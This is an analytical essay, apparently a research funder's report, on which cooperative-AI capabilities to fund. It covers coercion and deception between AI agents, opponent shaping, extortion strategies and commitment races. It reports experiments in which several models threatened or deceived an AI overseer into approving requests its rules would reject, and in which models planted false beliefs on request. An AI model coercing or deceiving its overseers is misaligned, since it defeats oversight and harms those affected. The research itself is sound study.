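Hatz is also a co-author of a paper by Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, which measures coercion between AI agents separately from persuasion and deception. Its acknowledgements don't mention her grant, so it may not be a formal product of the project. In three of its five settings, one AI agent sought approval from an AI overseer for something the overseer's rules gave it grounds to reject. On average, the approval rate rose by 31 percentage points when the first agent was instructed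 to deceive, 19 when it was instructed to persuade, and 6 when it was instructed to coerce. These figures are probably somewhat too high as measures of influence, because the instructed agents could keep trying after a rejection, unlike the agents in the comparison runs.

The overseers never gave a threat as their reason for approving a request. When they rejected a request after a threat, they mentioned the coercion 80% of the time. Smith and colleagues think the overseers may have approved the other requests because the arguments that came with the threats persuaded them, or because those arguments gave them a respectable way to give in.

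Coercion had a larger effect when two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users. The coercing agent got its preferred slot in 54% of runs, compared with 3% when it negotiated fairly. But up to 45% of the coercive runs ended without a meeting, which was worse for both sides.

The agents also differed in their willingness to coerce. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of the runs in which it was supposed to coerce an overseer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly all of their runs. Refusal by one developer's model offers limited protection, since an aggressive user can choose another model.

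We can learn little from these results about how well AI systems could coerce people, who may fear for their jobs or their families in a way that an AI overseer does not. Coercion was also possible only because the experimenters gave the requesting agent ways to penalise its overseer or a named person. Smith and colleagues consider such an arrangement poorly designed and not especially realistic for high-stakes uses. An organisation could therefore guard against coercion by taking away an agent's means of punishing others, even if it can't remove the agent's skill in making threats. Measuring coercion also carries some risk, because Smith and colleagues made their code and data public, and developers could in principle use such a test to train AI systems to coerce.

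### Would any capability pass?

The main objection to the robustness criterion is that a test strict enough to rule out all misuse would reject nearly every capability. Dafoe and colleagues count language translation as a tool that helps people cooperate, but a fraudster can also use it to reach victims in other countries. If even translation fails the test, a funder can't use the test to choose between projects.

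Restricting access makes the test easier to pass by changing who is likely to hold the capability. It works best against criminals who depend on someone else's service. It does little to prevent misuse by the firm that runs the service, and nothing to prevent misuse by a misaligned system that already has the skill. Restriction can also make it less likely that gains in coercive skill will cancel out, since both sides need to have them for that to happen.

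Some capabilities have a built-in safeguard because they work only if everyone affected agrees. The earlier example assumed that the target of a threat would refuse to take part, but a ransomware victim might gladly sign a contract that guaranteed the return of the files, because once the files are locked, the contract makes the victim better off. Such contracts would still do harm, because gangs that can count on being paid have more reason to attack. Consent therefore protects people fully only if the capability gives nobody a new reason to put them in a position where they would want to agree.

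The most general reply is to replace the absolute standard with a comparative one, which fits the Cooperative AI Foundation's goal of relative progress. Suppose project X would bring ordinary users a gain of 10 but allow the worst likely holder to do 4 of damage, while project Y would bring a gain of 6 and allow damage of 1. An absolute standard rejects both. A funder who gives damage and gains equal weight prefers X, by 6 to 5. A funder who doubles the weight on damage, because bad holders may be more active than expected, prefers Y, by 4 to 2. Funding neither should also be an option, since otherwise the funder would always approve something. X becomes worse than nothing when damage is weighted more than 2.5 times as heavily as gains, and Y when it is weighted more than six times as heavily.

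Defences against threats should do well by this standard. Clifton's agenda discusses surrogate goals, in which an agent acts as if it cared about something it doesn't really value, so that others threaten that instead and do no real harm if they carry out the threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. A criminal with a surrogate goal would be better protected against threats but would gain little power to make his own. The remaining risk is that he might only pretend to care about the substitute, and so escape penalties he deserved.

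## Neglect: would companies build it anyway?

Funding a capability that favours cooperation and resists misuse can still be a poor use of a charity's money if somebody else is about to build it, because the grant would mostly change who pays. The Cooperative AI Foundation therefore tries to count only its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with its money and what would have happened without it.

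On its mission page, the Cooperative AI Foundation asks of proposed research, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" It prioritizes improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support. Companies may do the work anyway, and so may academics. When several research groups are competing to solve the same problem, one of them will probably succeed whether or not the foundation funds it. *Research Grants 2025* (2025), the guidance for applicants, adds that the foundation is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results or patents, since such work can typically attract other money. It also acknowledges that neglect is often hard to judge.

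### Counting the years gained

A simple way to estimate a grant's benefit is to multiply the tool's value per year by the number of years the grant brings it forward. In a made-up example, one tool is worth 10 a year, and a company would release it six months after the funder could. Another is worth 3 a year, and nobody else would build it for four years. If the two grants cost the same, the first yields 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the second yields 3 × 4 = 12, so the funder should choose the second even though its tool is worth less per year.

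This result depends on a forecast of when other people will build the second tool. Suppose the probability that a company builds it after one year instead of four is *q*. The expected gain is then 3*q* + 12(1 − *q*), or 12 − 9*q*, which falls to 5, the gain from the first tool, when *q* is 7/9. The funder would therefore have to be about 78% sure of early competition before preferring the first tool. If the two tools' expected gains were closer, a small error in the forecast could reverse the choice.

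The discount can apply even to work done for safety's sake. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe discussed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Researchers motivated by safety developed the method, and it helped make chatbots useful products. Dafoe guessed that without any investment in safety and alignment, the market might have produced something equivalent about two years later. He still considers such investment worthwhile, but he would look for work that the market won't do in time.

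### What companies now supply

Companies have moved quickly to build the basic tools that agents need to deal with one another. Google developed the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a common standard that lets agents from different suppliers find each other, exchange messages and delegate tasks. It includes signed "agent cards", which use cryptography to confirm an agent's identity. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations grew from just over 50 in April 2025 to more than 150 a year later. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built the protocol into their cloud services.

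Standards for agent payments have followed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers how an agent proves that its user authorised a purchase, and more than 60 organisations support it. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, launched a body to govern x402, a standard that lets agents pay for things as part of an ordinary web request. Coinbase contributed the standard, and the body's 40 members include Visa, Mastercard, Google, Amazon Web Services and Stripe.

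These figures measure support, which is much easier to count than use. In late July 2026, Lumar's *AP2* (2026), a software vendor's guide, still described adoption of that protocol as early pilots. PaymentsJournal's *Industry-Backed x402 Foundation Is Aimed at Agentic Commerce Gaps* describes a market fragmented among competing protocols. Even so, a charity would now struggle to argue that agents will have no way to communicate, identify themselves or pay without its help.

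Other gaps remain. A signature can confirm which agent is making an offer, but not whether that agent will honour it. Proof that a user authorised a payment protects the user and the seller, but not anyone else the deal might harm. Two sellers' agents could use a common messaging standard to fix prices as easily as to arrange a delivery.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (11 June 2026) predicts that market forces will address some multi-agent problems while others "fall through the gaps". It focuses on large populations of agents that belong to different organisations, where there is a plausible economic reason to expect gaps. A company whose own agents interfere with one another bears the whole loss, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem. When the agents belong to a hundred companies, each company bears a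 small part of the loss and may wait for another to act.

The call also invites researchers to stress-test protocols for identity, reputation and commitment, so independent testing of a tool can be neglected even when its supply is secure. The same company can also do both commercial and charitable work. Google created A2A, and Google DeepMind is a partner in the call, which Google's charitable arm supports.

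### Critch's ratings

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tried to score neglect across whole fields in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). He rated ten areas on how much they would help prevent AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction. He separately scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and forecast its neglect for 2030. The table gives seven of the ten areas, with scores out of 10.

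| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability of machine learning | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability (making a model's reasoning understandable) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
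| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Critch calls his scores entirely subjective, and he made them with almost no deference to other researchers. His explanations are more useful than the numbers. He expected preference learning to stay well supplied because advertisers need to know what people want. He thought companies would become interested in interpretability once a poor understanding of their own models began to slow product development. He expected side effects to get less attention because harm is easier to punish legally when one party is responsible than when many parties cause it together, which is close to the gap the 2026 call describes.

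Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by letting them interact, is the area closest to cooperative AI. Critch gave it a helpfulness score of 2 because he thought companies would mostly use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He made a partial exception for research on cooperation between separately trained, competing agents, since it might prevent destructive conflict. But he warned that even this work could help machines cooperate in ways that exclude people. A funder who relied on the field's average score would miss the exception.

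Critch's definition of neglect also differs from the foundation's. He compares the technical progress already made with the progress needed, whereas the foundation asks whether the missing progress will come without its help. His 2030 forecast is therefore a better guide to the foundation's question than his 2020 scores. Multiplying helpfulness by neglect, a crude step that Critch doesn't take, shows how much the choice matters. With the 2020 scores, interpretability gets 48, second only to accountability at 56. With the 2030 forecast, it gets 16, behind accountability at 40, computational social choice at 28 and agent foundations at 21. But the forecast may assume that charities will pay for some of the progress, and if so, it understates what would be missing if they stopped.

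### Forethought's case for speeding up helpful tools

Even if the market eventually supplies most useful things, a funder may still gain a lot by getting some of them early. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes this case for AI applications that could help people survive the dangers of AI, including tools for automated negotiation and for checking that parties to a treaty comply. Forethought accepts that nobody is likely to bring an important application forward by decades. It thinks the possible gain may be only weeks or months for applications that are obviously profitable or fashionable, but many months or even years for those that are harder to envision or less profitable.

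Getting a tool slightly sooner can still matter, because it may change the order of events. The simple multiplication leaves this out because it assumes that a tool is worth the same in every year. Suppose the first tool from the earlier example would also prevent a one-off loss of 20, but only if it arrived before a dangerous capability did. If there is a 40% chance that the capability will arrive during the six months the grant gains, the grant is worth another 0.4 × 20 = 8. Its total is then 13, slightly more than the 12 for funding the tool that nobody else would build, but a strict rule against funding anything commercial would exclude the grant.

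Forethought suggests several ways to speed up an application:

- Collect specialised data, or build tests that give developers a target.
- Add software around an existing model to make it better at a particular task.
- Persuade companies or governments to spend more computing power on the application.
- Make the tool easier to use and prepare institutions to adopt it.

A funder can generally do these things alone, whereas delaying a harmful application often requires consensus. A shorter note, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, adds grants, prizes and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to pay for access to a capability once it exists. Its list of helpful capabilities includes AI that identifies mutually beneficial trades or treaties. The note argues that a country would benefit if its rival had such a tool too, so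 this candidate would do comparatively well on robustness to misuse. Forethought is more worried about commitment tools, which could start a race to extort opponents.

The weak point in the proposal is that charitable investment may achieve little. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) acknowledges that it may only displace work that companies would have done, and that better general models may make a specialised tool obsolete. Google's A2A protocol, a common language for agents, had more than 50 supporting organisations by April 2025, a month after Forethought published its essay. A charity that had begun work on such a language in March would have gained very little time. Forethought suggests choosing applications with weak commercial incentives, or aiming for a gain that arrives at a crucial moment or compounds afterwards.

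### Will advanced systems learn to cooperate unaided?

One objection is that cooperative skill will arrive with general ability. An agent that can't make deals is bad at its job, so companies have reason to train the skill, and a very intelligent system might learn it without being trained to. In the extreme version, which Dafoe named the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", AI systems that approach and pass human breadth of ability will become so good at cooperating that they solve the world's large collective problems. If that is true, developers could concentrate on making AI safe and leave those problems to the systems.

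AI systems do have some advantages over human negotiators. They can exchange far more information, and people can test many identical copies of a system to see how it behaves. But in the 80,000 Hours interview Dafoe gave reasons for doubt. People share a biology and much of a culture, so they can often guess what others want, and democracies can read one another's newspapers. AI systems may have unfamiliar goals, and may be willing to take all-or-nothing gambles that most people would refuse. It might help if they could inspect each other's internal workings, but an agent in the middle of a negotiation has little reason to allow it.

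Dafoe agrees that some cooperative skill will develop by default, but argues for having more of it early, relative to the other abilities of the agents in use. The hypothesis reduces the years gained in the calculation, though not necessarily to zero. If super-cooperative systems arrive in one year, the tool worth 3 a year gains 3 instead of 12. The hypothesis is a more serious problem for the foundation's long-term priorities, because improvements meant for 10 or 20 years from now are the ones such systems would be most likely to supply.

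Clifton, Anthony DiGiovanni and Sammy Martin examined the related question of whether technical work aimed specifically at AI conflict can add anything to work on capability and alignment. They give two necessary conditions for this. First, AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict on their own. Second, alignment, meaning that AI systems try to do what their overseers want, must be either insufficient to prevent conflicts the overseers wouldn't endorse or unnecessary for reducing them.

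Alignment would not be enough to prevent conflict if, for example, developers had locked in a design that could not make credible promises, so that AI agents faithful to their principals ended up in a fight none of those principals wanted. It would not be necessary if developers could make even a misaligned system less prone to conflict, perhaps by avoiding training conditions that reward spite. If alignment were both sufficient and necessary, separate work on conflict would be redundant, so a funder has to estimate how likely it is to be insufficient or unnecessary.

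### Tools without buyers

Companies may also be neglecting a tool because nobody would use it, in which case its yearly value is close to zero and bringing it forward achieves almost nothing. In the illustrative calculation, the neglected tool yields 12 only if people adopt it. If the chance of adoption is below 5/12, or about 42%, the commercial tool is the better choice, assuming that people are certain to use that one.

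The web's payment code is a good example of a tool that existed long before it had users. In 1991 Tim Berners-Lee reserved the code, 402, so that a website could tell a visitor that payment was required. According to BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40 Members* (2026), it stayed unused for 35 years because minimum credit card charges made tiny payments unworkable and advertising funded websites instead. The x402 standard is named after the code. Refining the code in 1995 would probably have achieved little, since the obstacle was the cost of payments.

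A useful tool can lack buyers if its benefits are spread so thinly over millions of people that none of them gains enough to pay for it. Regulators can then create a market by requiring the tool. Critch argues that governments rarely require something that looks technically impossible, and that a company can more easily dismiss a demand when the necessary methods are ten years away than when they are one year away. Publishing a method early can therefore make a later legal requirement feasible, which in turn gives the method users. A funder considering a tool without customers would want to know which regulator, court or platform might eventually insist on it.

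### Skills that others are already building

Neglect also matters for dual-use research, where arguing that others would build a capability anyway can look like an excuse. *Cooperative AI*, a personal post by a Cooperative AI Foundation staff member, accepts that cooperative abilities are dual-use but argues that people outside the field are already developing them. On this view, the field should study these abilities as they emerge and work on differential development instead of advancing them all.

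The same calculation applies to harm, so research on a skill can do damage even if companies would have developed it anyway. If a skill does 8 units of harm a year and research brings it forward by three months, the research adds 2 units of harm, and it has to produce more than that in better defences or understanding. If nobody else would have developed the skill for four years, the research adds 32. Neglect therefore raises the value of funding a good capability and makes funding a bad one worse, so a high score for neglect should never make up for a doubtful score on asymmetric benefit.

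A public benchmark for a dual-use skill could speed up the skill's development even if its designers only wanted to measure it. Forethought lists benchmarks as a way to accelerate an application, because developers can train against a score automatically or compete to raise it. Dafoe recommends benchmarks of cooperative skill for the same reason. A defence against manipulation, or a private assessment shared with the model's developers, would give other developers less to train on.

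## Modelling other minds

Theory of mind is hard to judge by these criteria because an agent makes the same inferences whether it means to help someone or exploit them. The agent infers the other party's beliefs and goals from what they say and do, then predicts how they would respond to each action it could take. Its own aims affect only the last step, when it picks the action with the response it prefers.

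Suppose a buyer values a used car at 100, and the seller will accept nothing below 60. The buyer notices that the seller has already bought another car and has cut the advertised price twice, and infers a limit of about 60. The buyer predicts that the seller would refuse 55 but accept 61 or 80. A buyer who wants a fair deal offers 80, which gives each side a gain of 20, while one who wants as much as possible offers 61 and gets 39 of the 40 available.

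Even a greedy buyer's estimate of the lowest price a seller will accept can benefit both sides, depending on what the buyer would have done without it. Suppose some sellers will accept no less than 60 and the others no less than 90, and the buyer makes each of them one whole-number offer.

| Sellers with a limit of 90 | Can the buyer tell the limits apart? | Buyer's average gain | Sellers' average gain | Total |
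|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No (offers 61 to all) | 19.5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 50% | Yes | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| 80% | No (offers 91 to all) | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| 80% | Yes | 15 | 1 | 16 |

When half the sellers have the higher limit, the buyer's skill makes deals possible that would otherwise have failed. When 80% do, every deal goes through even without the skill, so it only moves 6 from the sellers to the buyer.

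### Orders of inference

The seller can resist by modelling the buyer. A seller who works out that the car is worth 100 to the buyer may hold out for more than 61, so a careful buyer will try to hide how much they want it. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, measures the depth of such reasoning by its order of intentionality, the number of mental states it involves. "I think the seller wants a quick sale" has two. "I think the seller believes I want the car badly" has three. Some researchers don't count the reasoner's own thought, so their numbers are one lower.

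Modelling other minds more deeply is an advantage in competition. Street cites a negotiation experiment by de Weerd and colleagues in which artificial agents scored higher with each added order of theory of mind, up to five. Most people can't go beyond five orders, so Street warns that they may be unable to follow the reasoning of a system that can.

Cooperation seems to need less depth. According to research reviewed in *Mind Your Theory* (2024), people and animals can manage cooperative tasks with very shallow inference if they share norms or goals. Too much depth can even do harm, because an agent that looks for hidden motives in a friendly partner may mistake the partner for a threat. But an agent that always reasons shallowly may miss real malice.

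### Steering what another agent learns

If the other agent is still learning, a model of how it learns can be used to change its future behaviour. This is opponent shaping. An ordinary learner adjusts its behaviour to raise its own reward and treats its partner's behaviour as fixed. Let *x* stand for the settings that determine A's behaviour, *y* for B's, and *V*ᴬ(*x*, *y*) for A's expected reward. An ordinary learner moves *x* in whatever direction raises *V*ᴬ(*x*, *y*). Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), a method that Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, moves *x* in the direction that raises

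*V*ᴬ(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*), where Δ*y* = *η* ∂*V*ᴮ(*x*, *y*)/∂*y*

Here Δ*y* is the adjustment B is about to make to raise its reward, and *η* sets the size of that adjustment. B's reward also depends on *x*, so A can influence what B learns. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, A can return B's cooperation, which makes cooperating more rewarding for B. B then learns to cooperate more, which benefits A.

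Two ordinary learners reliably end up defecting against each other in this game. Two LOLA learners can arrive at tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*). But LOLA requires knowledge of B's learning rule and accounts only for B's next adjustment. Model-Free Opponent Shaping, a method from 2022, removes both limits by treating a long series of games, during which B keeps learning, as one larger game. A shaper that can plan this far ahead may find a strategy that scores higher than reciprocity.

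### Extortion without a threat

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player who remembers only the last round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can use a "zero-determinant" strategy to fix a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Some of these strategies are extortionate, meaning they guarantee that the player's gain over mutual defection is a multiple of the other player's.

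*Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) gives an example with a multiple of three, which works with the payoffs from the first section. The "change" column compares A's chance of cooperating next with what A has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0.

| Last round | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance that A cooperates next | Change | (A's payoff − 1) − 3 × (B's payoff − 1) |
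|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only A cooperated | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only B cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Both defected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, A's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling, so its changes average zero. Each number in the last column is 26 times the change beside it, so the column also averages zero. A's average gain over mutual defection is therefore three times B's.

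If B always defects, both players average 1 per round. If B always cooperates, A cooperates in 7/11 of the rounds, and B averages about 1.91 while A averages 3.73. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) notes that full cooperation is B's best reply. It also gives A more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. A doesn't have to announce a threat to get B to cooperate, as long as B learns which moves score higher.

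Extortion is less effective against partners who don't give in. If both players use a strategy that fixes their own gain at three times the other's, neither can gain anything. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) reports that extortion fails in evolving populations unless they are very small, and that generous strategies replace it.

Experiments on whether extortion works against people have had mixed results. In a laboratory experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so the generous strategies earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite result and suggests that the earlier participants may have had too little chance to learn. If so, people become easier to extort with practice.

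### Shaping between AI agents

To test whether language models can shape each other, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, to play repeated games. One copy, the ordinary learner, updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes and received a running count of past outcomes, so it could learn how its play changed its partner over time. The table gives average payoffs per round after training. The games use different payoffs from those in the first section.

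| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper first kept its partner cooperating and then gradually stopped cooperating itself. The partner received a payoff of less than 1, which it could have had by always defecting, so it did worse than the victim of a zero-determinant strategy. Yet total welfare rose from 2 to 4.06, so a funder who only added up payoffs would count this as a success. In the Stag Hunt, the same method solved a coordination problem and both players benefited.

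The researchers also achieved mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only after changing the shaper's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome. When they instead considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, the stable result was for the shaper to cooperate while its partner defected. These experiments used one small model, which chose between two fixed moves and couldn't talk.

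Agents that can all shape one another may do better. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks, not language models, on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, without knowing which it faced. It therefore had to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt, and the learners came to cooperate.

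To find out why, the researchers froze an adaptive agent and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which could only adapt, by planning around its adaptation. When the researchers then trained two extortionists against each other, each pushed the other to cooperate more. Learners that knew whom they were facing, or trained only with other learners, ended in mutual defection. Cooperation here depended on both sides having similar power to shape each other. This is similar to Dafoe and colleagues' argument that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out.

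### What language models can infer

Most tests of theory of mind in language models are based on the false-belief test for children. In the standard story, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the child has to say where Sally will look. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved about as many false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. But Tomer Ullman found that GPT-3.5 often failed when he changed a story slightly so that the character no longer held a false belief. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to longer chains of inference and compared five models with adults.

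Answering questions about a story doesn't require a model to act on what it infers. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 600 tasks in which they had to make characters believe something by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, a model could give someone a false belief about where a file is by letting them see it go into a drawer, sending them out and then moving it. In 440 of the tasks, the goal included at least one false belief. GPT-5 succeeded in 80% of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34%, while two older Claude models almost always failed. Forty people, recruited online and screened with two simple tasks, did significantly worse than GPT-5 and about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

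All the models, like the people, were better at giving characters true beliefs than false ones, because creating a false belief usually requires hiding something. Slater and colleagues call this a positive sign for alignment. But the gap was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the weaker models, so the advantage for honest uses may disappear as models improve. GPT-5 also carried out 74 of the false-belief tasks despite failing the matching questions, so quiz scores are a poor guide to what it can do. The characters always went where the model sent them, and the tasks measured whether models could deceive on request, not whether they would choose to.

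*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested models in competitive games. In one game, an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. An employee can repeat whatever has earned points before, or track how often the employer inspects. A more sophisticated employee also realises that shirking now may lead the employer to inspect later. Over 150 rounds against a computer that reasoned about the employee's expectations, GPT-5 averaged 0.533 points a round, not significantly different from people's 0.545. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against opponents at three levels of sophistication, and it was the only group whose results improved as opponents became more sophisticated.

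GPT-4.1 averaged 0.371 in the employee game, but 0.556 when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored higher with this prompt, though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. A higher score in such games therefore doesn't prove that a system models its opponent better. These systems all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well be stronger.

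### Does the skill lead to cooperation or deception?

No published experiment appears to compare theory-of-mind scores with skill at both cooperation and deception in the same models. Studies of only one or the other give little evidence that better scores lead to more cooperation. In *Cognitive Insights and Stable Coalition Matching for Fostering Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2024), language-model agents wrote programs together over five rounds, and those with lower theory of mind tended to cooperate more. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that language models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor standard reasoning aids reliably help.

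An agent can get better at inferring what others think without getting better at deceiving them. In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker-playing agents developed models of their opponents only if they had a lasting memory. Agents without expert knowledge of poker reached the same level of theory of mind as those with it, but deceived less precisely. Withholding memory or specialist knowledge might therefore limit deception more than trying to restrict theory of mind. *MINDGAMES* (2026) could help provide the missing evidence because it tests models in both cooperative games and games that reward deception.

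Research on people also links theory of mind to both cooperation and harm. Street cites evidence that children become more cooperative as their theory of mind develops, and that bullies who lead a group have better theory of mind than their followers or victims.

### Whether to promote it

Street argues first that theory of mind can help AI systems work out what people want. Someone who asks for help filing a tax return may want an adviser, a completed form or an explanation, and a system can help more if it infers which one. Mistakes can be more harmful when a system acts on its own. For example, an assistant that misreads a complaint about a boss might send a letter of resignation. The skill could also help an assistant recognise that a user asking about chemicals intends harm, or prevent misunderstandings between people, for instance by suggesting that a co-writer soften a comment.

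Theory of mind can also help potential victims of deception. *AVCORP* (2026) uses it to identify and resist deception. But a deceiver who expects this defence has a reason to model the detector, so research on detection may also show deceivers what they need to evade.

The case against promoting this skill is strong on all three criteria. Companies already have reasons to build systems that understand their customers, so it is unlikely to be neglected. Street points out that developers could use the same understanding to make users want products or vote a certain way, and persuasion experiments show how hard such influence can be to resist. The victim doesn't have to consent, either. The car's seller can refuse a contract but can't stop the buyer from drawing conclusions from two price cuts.

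The gains also tend to go to the more capable side. Street worries that people without access to a strong AI negotiator would lose out to those who have one. Giving everyone the same assistant would reduce this problem in the car sale, but it wouldn't help people dealing with a company or government that has a better system. So the case for promoting theory of mind is stronger when a system models the person it serves than when it models that person's opponent.

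### Preferences and weaknesses

It is difficult to separate learning what others want from learning their weaknesses, because a preference can also be a weakness. The seller's willingness to accept 60 is a preference, and a greedy buyer can exploit it. Some facts are more useful for increasing the total gain than for dividing it. If the buyer would pay 10 extra for delivery this week and delivery would cost the seller 2, discovering this adds 8 to the total. But a seller who learns how urgently the buyer needs the car can still demand most of the 10.

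Funders can more easily separate methods of learning about other minds than the facts those methods reveal. An assistant that asks what its user wants, states its understanding and invites correction gives the user a chance to object, while a system that infers hidden limits from someone's behaviour does not. Funders could also favour shallow inference, since cooperation seems to need less depth, though agents limited in this way would be easier to deceive. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) looks for differential progress mainly in the mechanisms around the skill of modelling minds, such as the reputation systems and mediators that Dafoe and colleagues proposed.

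Work on preferences is therefore the safer part to support, but Critch's ratings suggest that advertisers will pay for much of it anyway. A charity's money is more likely to make a difference for preferences that companies gain less from modelling, such as users' long-term goals. Street warns that systems trained to please may serve users' immediate wants at the expense of these goals, for example by never challenging a political bias that keeps someone from choosing the best candidate for their community. Companies have even less to gain from modelling the wishes of other people affected by their customers' deals.

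## Commitment devices: promises, threats and contracts

Two agents who understand each other perfectly can still end up with 1 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each knows that the other gains by defecting. They lack a way to make a promise binding. Dafoe and colleagues cite prominent work in political science which argues that rational parties fail to cooperate only when they lack information or can't commit. Language models also have trouble keeping promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues used a board game where players promised to pay for some of each other's moves. Six models failed to keep an average of 32% of those promises, ranging from 1% for the most reliable model to 94% for the least.

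Commitment is often the capability that cooperation needs most, but it is also among the most disputed, because anything that makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible.

### From a promise to extortion

As the first section showed, both players get 3 if A binds itself to cooperate only if B does, but a greedier rule can shift most of the gain to A. To see how far A can go, suppose it will defect with probability *q* even if B cooperates, and will always defect if B defects. B can expect 3(1 − *q*) by cooperating and still gets 1 by defecting, so complying is at least as good for B as long as

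3(1 − *q*) ≥ 1, or *q* ≤ 2/3

If B complies, A can expect 3(1 − *q*) + 5*q*, or 3 + 2*q*.

| *q* | B's payoff from complying | B's payoff from defecting | Result (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 3, 3 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 3.7, 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1 | 4.2, 1.2 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 4.3, 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1, 1 (B defects) |

At the limit of 2/3, B does no better than if neither player could commit, and A takes the whole gain. In practice A would choose a slightly lower *q* to give B a reason to comply.

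If both players bind themselves this way, the gain disappears. Let *a* and *b* be the chances that A and B cooperate. A's rule sets *a* = (1 − *q*)*b*, and B's rule sets *b* = (1 − *q*)*a*. Combining them gives *a* = (1 − *q*)²*a*, so if *q* is above zero, *a* and *b* must both be zero. Both players therefore defect and get 1, however small the greedy clause is. The same happens if one player is greedy and the other has bound itself to the fair rule, with *q* = 0.

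### Commitment races

The player who commits first does best, as long as the other learns of the commitment while still free to respond. Under the greedy rule with *q* = 0.6, let *r* be the chance that B has already committed to the same rule. If A commits, it gets 4.2 if B has not committed and 1 if B has, an average of 4.2(1 − *r*) + *r*. If A waits, it gets 1 if B has not committed and 1.2 if B has, an average of 1 + 0.2*r*. Committing is therefore better for A unless *r* is above 16/17, or about 94%, and the same reasoning applies to B.

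Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, described this danger in general terms in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Each therefore wants to commit before the others do. An agent wins this race if the others learn of its commitment before they make their own, regardless of who commits first in clock time.

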